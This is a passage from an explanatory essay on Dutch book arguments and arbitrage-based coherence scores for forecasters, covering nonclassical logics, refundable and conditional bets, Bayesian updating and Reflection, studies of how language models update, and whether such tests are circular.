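Paying 50 cents for a borderline patch has the same effect on this pair of tickets as ordinary logic, but not on a ticket for "the patch is red or it is not". In Kleene's three-valued logic, an "or" statement is as true as the truer of its two parts, so this ticket also pays 50 cents for a borderline patch. A forecaster could price it at 70 cents without being open to a Dutch book. Supervaluationism, another theory of vagueness, makes the "or" statement true even when neither part is. Someone certain that the patch is borderline could coherently give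 0% to "red", 0% to "not red" and 100% to "red or not red". These probabilities are still a weighted average of permitted outcomes, but they break the ordinary addition rule, which requires the first two to sum to the third.

Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński, in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that the usual notions of a bet and a Dutch book are very useful outside classical logic. One difficulty is that ordinary betting gives no guidance on what to pay for a half-true claim. Milne, in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, notes that Dutch book arguments for logics with intermediate truth values need payoffs that depend on those values. Whoever sets the payoffs has already made a choice about logic. The theorem holds for whichever outcome set they choose, so a Dutch book can't show that one logic is better than another.

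### Bets that can be called off

Prediction markets sometimes cancel a badly worded question and return everyone's money. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. An opponent who sells the forecaster a ticket on each, paying $1 if correct, normally keeps 10 cents. If the market might cancel both bets, the opponent could make nothing, so the guaranteed profit is zero. The same is true for any prices, even 100% for both sides, so every set of prices gets a perfect score.

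This is too lenient, since the opponent still risks nothing and will probably gain. If the forecaster also prices the chance of cancellation, the opponent can again make a sure profit. At a price of 10%, the opponent can spend one cent on a ticket that pays 10 cents if the market is cancelled, and then makes 9 cents either way.

Refunds are also the usual way to bet on conditional probabilities. Let A be "the US passes an AI law" and B be "Canada adopts an AI policy". Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to A, 60% to B given A, and 40% to both happening. The last figure should be 50% of 60%, or 30%. To exploit the error, an opponent can:

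- buy a $1 ticket on B given A for 60 cents, with a refund if A doesn't happen;
- buy a ticket for 30 cents that pays 60 cents if A happens;
- sell a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 40 cents.

| Outcome | B given A | A | A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +$0.40 | +$0.30 | −$0.60 | +$0.10 |
| A without B | −$0.60 | +$0.30 | +$0.40 | +$0.10 |
| Not A | $0 | −$0.30 | +$0.40 | +$0.10 |

Paleka and colleagues use the same three outcomes for their Cond check. If A doesn't happen, they record the conditional question as "None" and count the opponent's profit on it as zero. The other two questions always resolve, so the refund doesn't remove the sure profit. Their formula gives this forecaster a logarithmic score of 0.011, just enough to fail. But a forecaster that gives 0% to both A and "A and B" can still pass the check with any answer for B given A.

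### Forecasts that change over time

Under the simplest form of Bayes' rule, someone who learns A should set their new credence in B to their old credence in B given A. The rules of probability don't require this. As Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967, they relate only credences that a person holds at the same time, so someone could move from one coherent set of credences today to any other coherent set tomorrow without breaking the rules.

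David Lewis devised a Dutch book in the 1970s to fill this gap. Suppose the forecaster above, which gives A 50% and B given A 60%, plans to lower B to 40% if A happens. An opponent who knows the plan sells the forecaster the conditional ticket for 60 cents and buys from it, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if A doesn't happen. If A happens, the opponent buys the conditional ticket back for 40 cents, gaining 20 cents on it and losing 10 on the other ticket. If A doesn't happen, the opponent refunds the 60 cents and makes 10 cents on the other ticket. The forecaster loses 10 cents either way.

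The opponent needs to know the plan in advance, because it would need the opposite bets if the forecaster planned to raise B to 80%. A person with no fixed plan may change their mind in ways that break Bayes' rule without offering anyone a sure profit. Critics also compare a person's present and future credences to those of the married couple in Christensen's example, who can disagree without either being irrational.

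Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle, called Reflection, in 1984. It requires you to trust your future credences, so if you learned that you would give a claim 70% tomorrow, you should give it 70% now. Today's credence must therefore equal the credence you expect, on average, to have tomorrow. The person in Christensen's earlier example broke this rule by expecting to become too doubtful, which made them vulnerable to the three offers.

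That person had a good reason to distrust their future self, though. William Talbott gave a more ordinary case. If you are eating spaghetti tonight, you are sure of it, but you also know that in a year you will have forgotten the meal and will judge how likely it was only by how often you eat spaghetti. Reflection would require you to be equally unsure now. The principle is more plausible if it covers only changes in belief that come from learning, not from forgetting or confusion.

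Arbitrage scores based on one set of answers test neither rule. Paleka and colleagues call their checks "static". They did not add one for updating because three of the ten already cover conditional probabilities. But a model could pass all three by consistently giving B a 60% probability if A happens, and still give B 40% after being told that A has happened.

A proper test has to give the model the news and ask for its forecast again. To guarantee a profit, the tester also needs the model's response to every piece of news it might have received. Even then, a mismatch isn't always an error, because the news may contain more information than the condition did. For example, a report that the US had passed an AI law might also mention a narrow vote or a likely court challenge.

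### How well do language models update?

Several recent studies measure how far a model's updates depart from Bayes' rule, most of them without using bets. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models that had completed only the first stage of training, and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested updating with a version of Twenty Questions in which the models had to identify an animal. The researchers asked each model how well each animal fitted each answer, used Bayes' rule to combine those judgments, and compared the result with the model's own overall probabilities. They also invented a world of fictional proteins and gave the models all the relevant probabilities.

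Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models moved far from the Bayesian result after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals and matched the ideal program on the simpler protein tasks. On harder protein tasks, which required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly when it could only reason but matched the ideal program once it could run code.

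*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) also compared models' updates with those implied by the models' own stated probabilities. Some ways of asking for an update gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to produce a learned rule of thumb. Yet the rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities described the world poorly.

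For example, if a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having an illness and estimates that a positive test is nine times as likely in a patient who is ill as in one who isn't, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance of illness after a positive test. If the result is really only twice as likely, the right answer is about 18%, and a model that moved only to 20% would be less consistent but much more accurate. This may partly explain why the two studies differ, since the models in the protein world had the correct probabilities and departing from Bayes' rule could only make them less accurate.

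A test of consistency can also be too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, and found that their updates were close to what their own answers implied. But in one of the studies, at least 95% of each model's answers treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two explanations. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty in the other explanation, however likely the model thought it was before, unless the model had already ruled it out.

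Reflection can also be tested, because it implies that rational people should not be able to predict which way their credences will move. If they could, they should move them now. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to models choosing successive batches of experiments. It estimated the models' beliefs from both their written reasoning and their choices. By both measures, the models overreacted to new data.

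Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for predictable changes in a model's probabilities when it had no new evidence. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. These answers contained no new information about the world, so its probabilities should have stayed the same on average. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift, and further training to reduce it also helped without lowering accuracy. A stable average is necessary for this kind of coherence but doesn't prove it, because upward and downward changes can cancel out.

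Because of this drift, the probability a model gives can depend on how many times it has already answered. A tester who recorded only the first answer in each conversation would miss the drift.

### When a model writes the questions

A score also assumes that the tester has the logic of the questions right. Andrews suggests building events from a fixed list of outcomes, so that the relationships between them are "known by construction". Paleka and colleagues relied on GPT-4o instead. They say that making the detailed rules for resolving a combined question match the intended logic is difficult, and that only the newest models of the time could do it.

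Small slips in a question's wording are easy to miss. The title of one example question is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the rules also include a landing during 2030. A forecaster that followed the title would be answering a different question from one that followed the rules.

Such errors can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Suppose a model pairs "Will the law pass before July?" with "Will the law pass in July or later?" and labels them a claim and its negation. The pair leaves out the possibility that the law never passes. A forecaster could sensibly give each question 30%, but would then get a logarithmic score of 0.174 on the Negation check. If one pair in twenty had this fault, the average score would rise by about 0.009. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini's average on the Negation check was 0.036 for the news questions.

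Paleka and colleagues' filter should remove many faulty groups. Any that remain would affect all the forecasters, so they may not change the ranking much. But they would most penalize a model that read the rules carefully, since a careless one might treat the second question as a simple negation of the first and pass the check.

### Is the test circular?

Critics often say that Dutch book arguments assume what they are meant to prove, and an arbitrage score seems open to the same objection. The score is used to show that a forecaster broke the rules of probability, but the tester built those rules in by listing the outcomes, treating all the answers as one bettor's prices for both buying and selling, and adding up the bets. How serious this objection is depends on why we want forecasts to follow the rules.

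Andrews treats coherence as one standard of rationality that a tester can choose to apply. The reasoning is then not circular, because the score isn't an argument for the standard, just as an auditor can report that a company's accounts don't balance without defending double-entry bookkeeping. The score measures how far the answers are from the standard. It won't persuade someone who rejects the standard, but that person can recalculate it with a different outcome set. The 60/60 forecaster, for example, fails under three of the four treatments in the table above, so most disagreements about logic wouldn't change the verdict.

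Other people value coherence as a means to good decisions. On this view, the rules need support from outside the test. Part of that support is mathematical, since a positive logarithmic score guarantees that other forecasts would have been more accurate, provided that the outcome set is right. The rest has to come from experiments, and Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that following Bayes' rule can make decisions worse when a model's other probabilities are wrong. A score can identify forecasts that need attention, but only a comparison of accuracy or decisions can show whether making them coherent helped.

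A third view is that following the rules is part of what it is to have credences, just as moving diagonally is part of what it is to be a bishop in chess. The rules then need no further defence, but a bad score suggests that a model's answers aren't credences at all, rather than that its credences are irrational. Kim and colleagues describe a similar conclusion about updating in earlier work by Falck and colleagues, who found predictable drift in simple artificial tasks and concluded that language models can't in general be regarded as Bayesian.

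Taken strictly, this view is too demanding, because no person is perfectly coherent and so nobody would have credences. Yamin and colleagues allow that a decision-maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. If approximate coherence is enough, an arbitrage score could measure how close a model comes, but someone would still have to decide how close it must be to count as having credences.
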